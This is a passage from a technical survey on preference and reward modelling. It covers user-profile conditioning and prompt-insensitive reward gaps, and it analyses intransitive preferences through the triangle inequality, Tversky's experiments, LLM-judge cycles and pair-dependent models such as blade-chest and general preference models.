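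A user's past choices are more informative. Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the test comparisons as each user would. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo a few preferences from one user, asked it to infer the profile, and passed the inferred profile to the reversal-trained reward model.

| Information about the user | Average accuracy over the five profiles |
|---|---|
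| None | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 preferences | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 preferences | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 preferences | 76.2% |
| The true profile | 80.3% |

A profile inferred from 32 preferences gave 85% of the benefit of the true profile, and Pitis and colleagues report that 16 to 32 preferences were enough for most of the benefit. The gain was largest for users whose tastes conflicted with the reward model's defaults, and for one such user accuracy rose from 31.3% to 76.4%.

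This is a practical use of repeated judgments by the same person. A few dozen votes are enough because the language model has already learned which preferences tend to occur together. If someone has preferred technical answers three times, the model can estimate which answer they would prefer on a fourth topic. The simulated users were easy cases, however, because the same language model produced their choices and then inferred their profiles, and each user followed a single short description. Real people may be less consistent, and their needs can change from one question to the next.

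### Rewards that depend mostly on the response

A reward model that ignores a stated context scores responses as if the context had been left out, and the usual training loss does little to prevent this. Each pair of responses normally appears with only one prompt. The loss falls whenever the gap between the winner's and loser's scores widens, and a network can often widen it by learning what good responses look like in general.

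Mao and colleagues looked for this problem in QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model with strong benchmark results. They took response pairs from two of its training datasets, replaced each prompt with random prompts from the same dataset, and recalculated the reward gap between the two responses. The new gaps were still centred around the original values, which shows that the gaps depend little on the prompt. This does not show that the model would misjudge responses to a realistic prompt, because both responses are usually irrelevant to a random one and it is unclear what the right gap would be. The finding also concerns only one model.

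To measure the problem, Mao and colleagues split the reward gap into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the two responses, and a prompt-related part:

Δr(x, y1, y2) = Δr_related(x, y1, y2) + Δr_free(y1, y2).

They choose the prompt-free part so that the rest favours neither response on average:

average over x of σ(Δr(x, y1, y2) − Δr_free(y1, y2)) = ½.

The left side falls steadily as Δr_free rises, so a binary search finds the solution. If the gap is 3 under half the prompts and 1 under the others, the prompt-free part is 2 and the prompt-related part is +1 or −1.

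Mao and colleagues object to averaging rewards, and their definition averages probabilities instead. The prompt-free part therefore favours whichever response has an average win rate above one half. In the 70–30 medical example, B leads by 0.12, although its expected utility is lower. The result also depends on how likely each prompt is, given the two responses. For existing datasets, they give the original prompt a fixed probability and divide the rest equally among other prompts. If the original prompt had a probability of 1, the whole gap would count as prompt-free.

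Their training method prioritizes comparisons with a small or negative prompt-free gap and puts the others back for later. They reason that the network can already predict a comparison with a large prompt-free gap from the responses alone, so further training on it would mostly strengthen a general bias.

A first test used a dataset built so that the longer response won 80% of the time. Ordinary training on it averaged 50.6% on RewardBench, and the new method averaged 55.8%. With 300,000 ordinary preference examples and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the new method raised the average from 72% to 82%. A rival method that adds mismatched pairs of prompts and responses to the data reached 77%.

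Another of their tests comes closer to stated context. For half of the comparisons, they added to the prompt a request for the shortest or longest possible response and reversed the label to match. Ordinary training on the mixture scored 46.4% on RewardBench, while the new method scored 51.6%. Training on the original comparisons alone scored 52.0%. Mao and colleagues explain that the new method gave priority to the original comparisons because the reversed ones were easier to predict from length. The method therefore protected the model from a misleading shortcut rather than teaching it to follow requests about length.

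A prompt-free gap can be correct. An answer full of invented facts is worse than an accurate one under nearly any prompt, and a good reward model should have learned that. A prompt-free gap is harmful when it outweighs a real reason in the context to prefer the other response.

### Tests on newer models

In 2026, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested newer models by replacing every prompt with the same generic instruction. They measured the level of the scores, not the gap between two responses. On the HelpSteer data, 60% of the variation in Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores and 55% of the variation in Claude Haiku 5.5's was between prompts. Those shares changed by less than 6 percentage points when the generic instruction replaced the prompts. On its own, this might suggest that the models hardly used the prompt.

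However, the scores agreed much less with human ratings when the generic instruction replaced the real prompts. The correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58, depending on the model, to between −0.03 and 0.15. Responses to the same prompt still got similar scores, perhaps because they share a topic and a style, but without the real prompts those scores lost most of their relation to quality.

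*RMGAP* (2026) tests preferences between responses more directly. Each item has four responses in different styles, and a language model writes a separate prompt to suit each one. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a longer, chatty explanation is paired with a request for material for a community safety workshop for teenagers. Unlike a random prompt, each prompt gives a sensible reason to prefer one response.

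Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averages 70.0 out of 100 on this benchmark. The Llama 3.1 version from the same series averages 68.0, and its predecessor, built on a Llama 3.1 model of the same size, averages 64.7. The newer training improved the model's ability to match a response to its prompt by only about three points. Since language models wrote the prompts and chose the preferred response for each, some of the remaining errors may be reasonable disagreements about style.

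## Cycles that disappear once the context is given

In the medical example, the pooled votes can be circular even though no individual's preferences are. The table gives the win rates that follow from the utilities in each context, and the average win rates if the three contexts are equally common.

| Context | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 73.1% | 73.1% | 11.9% |
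| Lay adult with time | 11.9% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Emergency | 73.1% | 11.9% | 73.1% |
| Equal mixture | 52.7% | 52.7% | 52.7% |

In the mixture, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each pair appears equally often, every answer wins 52.7% of its comparisons with one rival and 47.3% with the other. A model without context ranks answers by their average win rate, so it gives all three the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair. The conditional model reproduces all nine probabilities in the upper rows, and therefore their averages. The cycle is weak, so an analyst would need about 2,700 votes on a pair for an 80% chance of distinguishing 52.7% from 50% at the 5% significance level.

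A much stronger cycle appears if each group judges a different pair. Suppose clinicians compare only A with B, lay adults only B with C, and people in an emergency only C with A. Every win rate is then 73.1%. The context-free model still predicts 50% throughout, and the conditional model still fits perfectly. But with one pair per context, the conditional model could fit any three win rates. Because clinicians never judged C, its perfect fit is no evidence that their preferences are transitive.

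### How strong a cycle can mixing produce?

Mixing contexts can produce a cycle of 52.7% but not one of 73.1%, and the reason takes three steps.

1. Suppose a person in some context ranks A, B and C without ties. At most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" are then true, because all three together would be a cycle.
2. Average over the contexts. If all three pairs draw on the same mix of contexts, the average number of true statements is the sum of the three win rates, so

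P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2.

3. Bradley-Terry choices are noisy, but the random utility derivation extends the result to them. On any one occasion, the impressions that the three responses make put them in an order, so a single context is already a mixture of orders.

This is the triangle inequality. The same argument applied to the opposite cycle shows that the sum is also at least 1. Step 2 requires pair-independent contexts, meaning the distribution of contexts does not depend on which two responses people compare.

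The win rates in the equal mixture add up to 1.58, which the inequality allows. When each group judges its own pair, the sum is 2.19. No pair-independent mixture of transitive contexts could produce that sum, so an analyst could rule one out from the three win rates alone. If all the win rates in a cycle of three are equal, mixing can explain rates of up to 66.7%. For a cycle of k responses the limit is 1 − 1/k, because an order can agree with all but one of the k links. A cycle of ten responses, each beating the next 90% of the time, could therefore come entirely from transitive contexts.

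*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates the inequality with two academic advisors. Jim's advisor chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. These majorities form a cycle, but a mixture of orders explains them, because she teaches near a different one of the three on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays and always picks the closest. Her win rates add up to exactly 2, which the inequality allows. Bob's advisor chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His majorities have no cycle, but no mixture of orders can explain them, because his sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1. If he were choosing by distance, he would have to prefer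 the alumni centre to the coffee shop at least 80% of the time, wherever he taught.

A violation of the inequality too large to be sampling error shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. The contexts may differ between pairs, as when clinicians judge only the pair A and B. Preferences within some context may really be circular. Or the utility of a response may depend on the response it is compared with, which is called pair-dependent utility. An experimenter can rule out the first explanation by assigning pairs to people at random. If contexts were recorded and people in each context judged every pair, an analyst can instead reweight the votes so that every pair has the same mix of contexts.

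### Longer lists and McGarvey's theorem

With more responses, majority preferences can form patterns far more complicated than a single cycle. In 1953 David McGarvey proved that every such pattern can arise from voters who each have a transitive order. His proof shows how to construct these voters, and the same construction works with contexts in place of voters.

Suppose there are four responses and we want a majority to prefer A to B. Take one context with the order A, B, C, D and another with the order D, C, A, B. Both put A above B but disagree about every other pair, so those votes cancel. Adding two such contexts for each pair of responses can produce any set of majorities. With n responses, this takes n(n − 1) equally common contexts, and each majority is 1/2 + 1/(n(n − 1)). For ten responses, that is 90 contexts and majorities of 51.1%. If judgments within a context follow the Bradley-Terry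 formula, large enough utility gaps make the choices nearly certain and leave the majorities intact.

Far fewer contexts are enough. Richard Stearns showed in 1959 that n + 2 suffice, and in 1964 Paul Erdős and Leo Moser reduced the number to the order of n/log n. No lower order is possible. There are n! ways to rank n responses, so k contexts can produce at most (n!)ᵏ combinations of rankings, and these must cover all 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns of majorities. For 100 responses, some patterns need at least ten contexts.

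A pattern of majorities alone can therefore never refute the claim that every context has a transitive order, but the pattern and the sizes of the majorities together can. In 2002 Noga Alon proved that any pattern among n responses can occur with every majority exceeding one half by at least a constant divided by √n, and that for some patterns this bound cannot be improved except in the constant. If a long list of responses had such a disorderly pattern and every majority was lopsided, mixing contexts with transitive orders could not explain it.

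### Are people's preferences ever circular?

The best-known evidence for circular preferences comes from an experiment that Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles, each with a slightly larger prize and a slightly smaller chance of winning than the next. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize. Between the two extreme gambles, he expected them to find the difference too large to ignore and take the better chance, which would complete a cycle.

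According to *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), Tversky tested 18 students in a preliminary session and kept the eight who showed this pattern. These eight then judged each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions. Tversky concluded that five of them violated weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that the majority preferences contain no cycle. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in his statistical test, and their corrected test left only one significant violation. Ranyard and colleagues used a more accurate method and found three.

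Regenwetter and colleagues object to using weak stochastic transitivity as the criterion. Like Jim's advisor, a student whose tastes shift between sessions can violate it without ever having a circular preference. They therefore tested whether the choices could come from any mixture of strict orders. For up to five options, win rates can come from such a mixture exactly when they satisfy the triangle inequalities, and five gambles give 20 of these. With six or more options, win rates can satisfy every triangle inequality and still not come from a mixture of orders. Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one inequality, but only one did so clearly beyond sampling error, with a p-value of 0.01. Another was borderline at 0.05.

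They also reanalysed 107 sets of choices pooled across participants. Twelve fell outside the limits, four of them significantly, which is about as many as chance would produce. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because pooling people with different tastes makes the inequalities easier to satisfy and so could hide a few individuals with circular preferences.

Regenwetter and colleagues then ran a new experiment on individuals, this time without selecting them. Eighteen students judged three sets of five gambles, two with cash prizes and one with prizes such as film rentals. Each student judged every pair 20 times, with other gambles in between to make it harder to remember earlier answers. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, two violated the inequalities significantly, both from the same student. To check that the test could have detected more violations, the researchers simulated data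 from 1,000 randomly drawn tables of win rates that no mixture could produce, and the test rejected 76.6% of them. Random tables are fairly easy to reject, though, and the test may be worse at detecting the mild cycle that Tversky predicted.

*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, a reply by Birnbaum (2011), shows that a person can satisfy the triangle inequality without having transitive preferences. Suppose someone judges all three pairs in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 all three choices are reversed. Every round is a cycle, yet the three win rates are 66% each and sum to 1.98, which is within the inequality's limit of 2. Birnbaum recommends analysing the pattern of choices within a round instead of the win rate for each pair. Judgments made close together are more likely to share a context, so a cycle that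 keeps recurring within rounds is harder to attribute to changing tastes.

He also questions the assumption that a person's choices are independent. In the new experiment, 15 of the 18 students gave more similar answers in rounds close together than in rounds far apart, which suggests that their preferences drifted. One student's choices formed the same cycle among four gambles in 12 of 20 rounds. The chance of that would be at most 0.8% if the choices were independent and came from transitive orders, although such a cycle could have appeared in any of five sets of four gambles.

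Birnbaum nevertheless agrees that the evidence for Tversky's kind of intransitivity is slight. In an earlier study with Roman Gutierrez, he estimated that about 1% of participants truly had circular preferences in one version of the gambles. *Risky decision making* likewise notes that later experiments did not reproduce Tversky's pattern.

Ranyard and colleagues disagree, and count several replications. They cite an analysis by Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober that measures how much better or worse a transitive model explains the data than an unrestricted model. It showed strong evidence against the triangle inequalities for three of Tversky's eight students, and similar analyses of four replications showed such evidence for about a quarter of the participants. The two sides disagree partly about the burden of proof. A significance test rejects the transitive model only if the data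 are very unlikely under it, while the other method does not favor either model in this way. Both sides' results are compatible with most people having a transitive order and choosing with some noise. The dispute is about a minority, and even for them a violation may mean that the comparison itself changed how they weighed prizes against chances.

### When the options depend on the person

In Tversky's experiment every student judged every pair, but outside the laboratory people often see options that somebody has picked for them. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, study what happens when the choice set (the options on offer) depends on the chooser's tastes.

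In one example, a quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog over a cat 25% of the time. The rest are dog people, who choose the dog 75% of the time. Nobody chooses a fish. Cat people are offered only a cat and a dog 75% of the time, and all three animals the other 25%. Dog people are offered two animals 25% of the time and all three 75% of the time. Half of the people offered two animals are therefore cat people, and 50% of this group choose the dog. Nine in ten of those offered three animals are dog people, and 70% of this group choose the dog. The fish seems to make dogs more attractive, although it doesn't change anyone's preference between cats and dogs. If everyone saw the same options, 62.5% would choose the dog with or without the fish.

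If choice sets do not depend on the chooser, no mixture of people with fixed utilities can produce this result. Adding an option never makes any of the others more likely to be chosen, a property called regularity that still holds after averaging over people. Regularity therefore constrains choices from larger sets as the triangle inequality constrains choices from pairs. If choice sets can depend on the chooser, Tomlinson and colleagues prove that any table of choice probabilities can be reproduced by some population of consistent choosers. They construct one chooser for each choice set, with exactly the utilities needed, and show that set to nobody else. The medical example with one pair per context uses the same construction.

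They found signs of the problem in two surveys of travel in San Francisco that researchers often use to demonstrate context effects, in which the available options affect people's preferences. Among commuters with a certain set of options, 72% drove alone, compared with 83% of those who had the same options plus cycling. But the researchers who prepared the data had inferred each person's options from the survey answers. For instance, they counted walking as an option only for trips under four miles, and driving only for people with a licence and a car in the household, so people with different options also differed in other ways.

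Tomlinson and colleagues compared models with and without context effects, before and after adding each chooser's recorded characteristics. The table shows how much the context effects improved the log-likelihood.

| Dataset | Gain without chooser characteristics | Gain with them | p-value with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel to work | 85 | 20 | 0.08 |
| Travel to shops | 96 | 29 | 0.36 |
| Expedia hotel bookings | 2,345 | 2,294 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |

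In both travel surveys, most of the apparent context effect disappears once the model includes the traveller. There may still be a small effect on commuters (p = 0.08), but the original result was largely an artefact.

For hotel bookings the effect hardly changes, so it may be real. However, the recorded characteristics are details such as the length of the stay and the number of children, and Tomlinson and colleagues doubt that these capture what people want from a hotel. They tried a second correction, which gives more weight to bookings from search results that a traveller with those characteristics was unlikely to see. This approximates search results that do not depend on the traveller. The context effects involving price became weaker but did not vanish. Without information about the choosers, no analysis could tell a real context effect from differences among the choosers, since a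 suitable mix of people can produce the same choices as any context effect.

### An equivalence between transitive and nontransitive models

A result from economics seems to go further, and to make the whole question unanswerable. Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023), in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, start with a set of options, each with a value v_a that someone has measured separately, for example by asking what people would pay for it. In their nontransitive model, the strength of preference for an option, T_a(v), can depend on the values of all the options in the set. People choose each option with a probability proportional to its strength:

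p_a(v) = T_a(v) / Σ_b T_b(v).

On its own this rules out nothing, because T could be any table of choice probabilities. Fosgerau and Rehbeck therefore assume that T is continuous and add a condition called cyclic monotonicity. Take any series of value lists v¹, v², …, vᴵ that returns to its start, so that the list after vᴵ is v¹. The condition is

Σ_i Σ_a p_a(vⁱ) · (v_aⁱ − v_aⁱ⁺¹) ≥ 0.

One consequence is that raising the value of a single option never makes people choose it less often.

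The transitive model lets each value enter only on its own. People behave as if they picked the probabilities p that maximise

Σ_a v_a p_a − C(p),

where C is a convex cost that makes some probabilities more attractive than others. If C(p) = Σ p_a log p_a, the result for two options is the Bradley-Terry formula. Fosgerau and Rehbeck prove that the two models allow exactly the same behaviour.

- To get from the nontransitive model to the transitive one, they use a theorem of R. Tyrrell Rockafellar. A continuous function that satisfies cyclic monotonicity is the gradient of some convex function f(v). A standard transformation of f, its convex conjugate, then supplies the cost C.
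- In the other direction, the probabilities that are best for the values vⁱ must do at least as well there as those that are best for vⁱ⁺¹. Adding up these inequalities around the series cancels all the costs and leaves cyclic monotonicity.

One application is to experiments where improving one option makes people choose a different one more often. This might happen because the improvement changes how people look at the other options, or because they like to vary their choices in a certain way. Choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so Fosgerau and Rehbeck suggest also using decision times or brain imaging.

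The theorem does less to explain cycles than its title suggests, because it covers one set of options at a time and the cost may differ between sets. Suppose that options A, B and C have equal values, and that the cost for each pair is the Bradley-Terry cost minus the probability of choosing one favoured option. If the favoured option is A against B, B against C and C against A, each wins 73.1% of the time. Each pair fits the transitive model on its own, but the three together violate the triangle inequality. The equivalence shows that choices from a single set cannot reveal a nontransitive preference of this kind. Comparing several pairs can still provide evidence of one if the analyst has reason to think the cost stays the same from pair to pair.

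### Cycles that survive a fixed prompt

Language models that judge other models' answers allow an unusually direct test, because an experimenter controls all their input. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' responses to the same instruction. For each instruction, they had the judge compare every pair of responses from three models and counted how often its preferences formed a cycle. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and they averaged the results.

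With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, between 4.0% and 8.5% of instructions produced a cycle, depending on which three models had written the responses. The rate was highest when the models were similar in quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% for every group of models. Deciding each comparison by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycles are better evidence that it could hardly tell the responses apart than that it had firm circular preferences. Both judges date from 2023, so these rates may not hold for current models.

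The judge's bias towards one position explains many of the cycles. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the order of the two responses reversed at least one of the three preferences on over 96% of instructions. Cycles were also more common on instructions where GPT-4-Turbo's preferences depended on the order, but some remained where swapping reversed none of its preferences. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the position bias but increased the number of cycles. Giving it a checklist of criteria slightly reduced the number of cycles.

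The cycles vanished when Xu and colleagues averaged the win rates of 20 models over all instructions. They did find milder departures from the Bradley-Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo's responses tied with GPT-4o's at 50%, and GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, so under that model GPT-4-Turbo's should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. The actual figure was 72%. The judge may not have been inconsistent, because an average over different instructions generally does not follow a Bradley-Terry model. Going from GPT-4-Turbo to GPT-4o to Claude 3 Opus and back, the win rates add up to 0.50 + 0.68 + 0.28 = 1.46, well within what a mixture of transitive instructions allows.

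The cycles on single instructions are harder to explain by hidden context. Jim's advisor had moved between buildings, and a student's tastes may drift from week to week, but a language-model judge carries nothing over from one comparison to the next. Xu and colleagues also set the judge's sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its output. Some of the cycles may come from near-ties, because the count treats a preference of 49% as a reversal, just like one of 0%. In the rest, the instruction and the judge were the same in all three comparisons, and only the pair of responses changed.

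## When the pair being compared is part of the context

A model can allow for cycles that survive a fixed context by letting a response's utility depend on its rival. Write u(x, y1; y2) for the utility of y1 in context x when the alternative is y2. The choice formula becomes

P(y1 beats y2 given x) = σ(u(x, y1; y2) − u(x, y2; y1)).

Without further restrictions, this pair-dependent utility fits any table of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. If L is the log-odds of y1 over y2 in the table, setting u(x, y1; y2) = L/2 and u(x, y2; y1) = −L/2 gives the required difference of L. Each pair has its own two utilities, so fitting one pair does not affect any other. If rock, paper and scissors each win 95.3% of the time against the move they beat, every move has a utility of 1.5 against the move it beats and −1.5 against the move that beats it.

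If utility can depend on the pair in any way, the model can't use votes on some pairs to predict votes on others. However many votes people cast on A against B and on B against C, the probability that A is preferred to C could still be anything. Useful models restrict how utility depends on the pair to make such predictions possible.

### Judging by the features that stand out

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, start from a study in which people judged which of two US legislative districts had the more compact shape. District A beat B 100% of the time, B beat C 67% of the time, and A beat C only 70% of the time, which violates strong stochastic transitivity. Bower and Balzano suggest that people compare two items on the few features that stand out. A's outline is clearly different from the other two, while B and C look alike, so people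 comparing B with C have to weigh all the features. This would explain why people are divided between B and C, but not why A beats C so much less often than it beats B.

In their model, every item i has d known features U_i1, …, U_id, and one set of weights w applies to all comparisons:

P(i beats j) = σ( Σ w_k (U_ik − U_jk) ), with the sum over the features k in τ(i, j).

Here τ(i, j) is the set of features that people use to compare items i and j. If it always contains all d features, the model uses the ordinary linear utility. Bower and Balzano propose a top-t rule, which keeps the t features whose values vary most between the two items. The variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference, so these are the features with the t largest differences. The rule doesn't use the weights, so it can select a feature that hardly matters to anyone. The rule also depends on units,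 since a length varies far more in centimetres than in metres.

One fixed set of weights can produce a cycle. Suppose three responses to a prompt have the following scores, with weights of 1 for accuracy, 1 for clarity and 0.5 for brevity.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Utility on all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Q | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| R | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 |

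With t = 1, people compare each pair on the feature with the largest gap.

| Comparison | Feature kept | Win rate on that feature | Win rate on all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| P over Q | Accuracy | σ(3) = 95.3% | 73.1% |
| Q over R | Clarity | σ(3) = 95.3% | 62.2% |
| R over P | Brevity | σ(1.5) = 81.8% | 18.2% |

The three win rates in the cycle sum to 2.72, which exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 2, so no pair-independent mixture of transitive contexts could produce them. With t = 2 the cycle disappears, but P beats R only 62.2% of the time, less often than P beats Q (88.1%) or Q beats R (73.1%). That still violates moderate stochastic transitivity.

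Bower and Balzano treat the ranking on all features, P above Q above R, as the true ranking. They assume that anyone who could rank all the items at once would use every feature, and they regard the cycle as a distortion caused by seeing only two items at a time. The formula for pairs would fit the votes equally well without that assumption.

### Learning the weights

Once the analyst has fixed the selection rule, fitting works as it does for the ordinary linear utility, but uses trimmed differences, which contain zeros for the features people ignored. The condition for identifying the weights is that the trimmed differences, over all pairs of items, span the d-dimensional feature space, just as the untrimmed differences must for the ordinary linear utility.

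Trimming can make the feature weights easier or harder to determine. In the example, the full differences between P, Q and R span only two dimensions, because the difference between P and R is the sum of the other two. A model that uses all the features therefore cannot determine three weights from these items. Each trimmed difference isolates a different feature, so together they determine all three weights if the selection rule is correct. But if brevity were never the largest gap, its weight could not be estimated from pairwise votes, although the full ranking would still depend on it.

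For m comparisons of randomly drawn pairs, Bower and Balzano prove that, once m is large enough, the error satisfies

‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ C · (eᵇ/λ) · √( (β²d + β√d) log(4d/δ) / m )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here b is the largest utility gap on the features people use, β is the largest gap in any one of those features, and C is a constant. The quantity λ measures how much evidence a random comparison provides about the direction in feature space that the data cover least. It is positive exactly when the span condition holds. The exponential in b is the familiar penalty for lopsided pairs.

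If all these quantities stay constant, about d log d comparisons are enough to keep the error bounded. When people use one feature per comparison and use each equally often, λ shrinks in proportion to 1/d, and the requirement rises to about d² log d. This is because each weight receives only m/d comparisons, so its squared error is about d/m, and the d errors add up to d²/m. The number of comparisons needed to get the ranking right is proportional to one over the squared gap in full utility between items.

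### Districts and shoes

For the district data, Bower and Balzano trained on 5,150 comparisons of 94 pairs, with 27 features per district. They then compared the resulting ranking with people's rankings of whole sets of districts, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Over seven test sets, the salient-feature model averaged 0.35, compared with 0.21 for the linear model with all features and 0.28 for a small neural network that gives each district a single utility. It scored higher than each of the other two models on six of the seven sets.

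None of the 48 triples that Bower and Balzano could check formed a cycle, though 17 violated strong stochastic transitivity and 3 violated the moderate version. There is more direct evidence of distortion in the 20 pairs of districts that appeared in both the direct comparisons and the rankings. For four of these pairs, most people preferred one district in the direct comparison, but the other usually came higher when people ranked a whole set. This supports the idea that seeing only two items changes the judgment, but the sample is very small.

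The second dataset contains comparisons of shoes, such as which of two looks sportier or more comfortable. The aim was to predict new comparisons, and the salient-feature model did no better than the one with all features. Both scored between 73% and 80% on easy pairs and between 56% and 60% on hard ones. The salient-feature model recovered rankings better on the districts, but the shoe data provide no evidence that it also predicts pairwise choices better.

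### Alternatives that change each other's utility

The salient-feature model needs a list of features. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, do without one and let every alternative on offer raise or lower the utility of the others. They begin with an unrestricted model, which economists call the universal logit, in which each item has a separate utility in every possible choice set. They then assume that the effects of the alternatives simply add up. In the resulting context-dependent random utility model (CDM), the probability of choosing item i from the set S is

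P(i from S) = exp(Σ u_iz) / Σ_j exp(Σ u_jz),

where each inner sum runs over the other items z in S, and u_iz is what item i's utility gains or loses from the presence of z. For ten items, Luce's model has 9 free parameters, the CDM has 89 and the universal logit has 4,097.

With two items, the formula reduces to σ(u_ij − u_ji), which is the unrestricted pair-dependent utility again. The assumption of additive effects has consequences only for larger sets, so pairwise votes can't test it. They also can't determine the parameters. Suppose that among three responses, A beats B 73.1% of the time and all other pairs tie. B's presence might raise A's utility by 1, or A's presence might lower B's by 1. If all three responses were on offer, A would win 57.6% of the choices in the first case and 42.2% in the second.

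Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of a single size never determine a CDM. Choices from all sets of two different sizes are enough, unless those sizes are two and the size of the full list. So for a list of four or more items, data on every pair and triple would suffice.

They fitted the CDM to the two surveys of travel in San Francisco, where it predicted held-out choices better than Luce's model or a mixture of several such models. A statistical test also rejected Luce's axiom, with a p-value of 10⁻⁷. But Tomlinson and colleagues later traced most of the apparent context effect in these surveys to differences between travellers. A second application is more convincing because the task itself makes the answer depend on the alternatives. People saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the other two. A mountain is the odd one out beside two beaches but not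 beside another mountain and a beach. The CDM again predicted held-out choices better than the rival models.

Asking the same people about different sets avoids the problem with the travel surveys. Li and Zhao (2023), in *Pacos*, had 647 people choose a seller of bathroom scales in two markets. In one, 45% chose seller 3 and 40% chose seller 4, while in the other the figures were 25% and 53%. They explain the shift partly by weights on price and reputation that change with the sellers on offer, a gradual version of the top-t rule. But the totals do not prove that anyone changed their mind about the two sellers, because the other sellers in the second market could have attracted people who would otherwise have chosen seller 3.

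A CDM for a fixed list cannot score a new item. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) removes this limitation by using neural networks to compute both an item's own utility and the effect of each alternative from the items' features.

### Blades and chests

In 2016 Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims proposed a model for contests between players in which each player has two vectors, a "blade" for attack and a "chest" for defence. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) gives the formulas for its two versions. One uses distances:

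log-odds(a over b) = ‖blade_b − chest_a‖² − ‖blade_a − chest_b‖².

A player therefore does well when its blade is near the opponent's chest and the opponent's blade is far from its own chest. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) explains how this produces rock-paper-scissors. The three chests are at the corners of a triangle, and each move's blade is at the chest of the move it beats. If the triangle's sides have length 2, each move wins against the move it beats with log-odds of 4, or 98.2% of the time.

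The other version replaces distances with inner products:

log-odds(a over b) = blade_a · chest_b − blade_b · chest_a.

Seshadri and colleagues show that the blade-chest model is a CDM restricted to pairs, where each effect u_iz is the product of two short vectors. Pairwise results therefore cannot determine the blades and chests, so it would be a mistake to interpret a fitted blade as a measure of a player's attack.

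Short vectors restrict the model. According to *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018), the model performs well when vector length grows in proportion to the number of players, but the number of parameters then grows with the square of the number of players, as in the unrestricted table. The likelihood is not concave, so a fitting algorithm can stop at a poor solution. The published results also deserve some caution, because *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* (2019) reports a failed attempt to reproduce them exactly with the released code.

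Chen and Joachims also made the vectors depend on features of the contest. The inner-product formula then reads

log-odds(y1 over y2 given x) = blade(x, y1) · chest(x, y2) − blade(x, y2) · chest(x, y1).

Rain might help a tennis player against one opponent and hurt them against another. A single utility for each player in each kind of weather cannot fully express this. *Learning Flexible Generalization in Video Quality Assessment* (2026) uses the model to combine votes on which of two videos looks better, with the viewing conditions as context.

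### Scoring pairs of responses to a prompt

A language model can score a pair directly by reading the prompt and both responses together and outputting a preference. This pair scorer can represent cycles, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out two drawbacks in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. Comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 readings, whereas a reward model needs only 100. The result also depends on which response comes first, even after training on randomly ordered pairs.

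Their general preference model instead reads each response once, with its prompt, and gives it k pairs of numbers, p_l and q_l. The score is

log-odds(y1 over y2 given x) = Σ_l λ_l(x) · [p_l(x, y1) q_l(x, y2) − p_l(x, y2) q_l(x, y1)],

where the weights λ_l(x) depend only on the prompt. This is the inner-product formula again, with p as the blade and q as the chest. Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so their order has no effect. If k = 1 and q is the same constant for every response, the formula reduces to conditional Bradley-Terry. With enough pairs of numbers, it can reproduce any table of win probabilities for the responses to a prompt. Its predictive content then comes from keeping k small and using one network for all prompts.

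Zhang and colleagues scale each response's vector to length one, so when k = 1 the responses lie on a circle. The score is λ times the sine of the angle from y1 to y2, so each response beats those in the half circle ahead of it. Three evenly spaced responses form a cycle in which each beats the next 85.0% of the time when λ = 2. No fourth response can beat all three, because no half circle contains them all.

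Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that this problem persists in a weaker form for larger k. For any fixed k, some cycle leaves no room for a response that beats all its members. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary utility difference to the score:

log-odds(y1 over y2 given x) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) + cyclic part.

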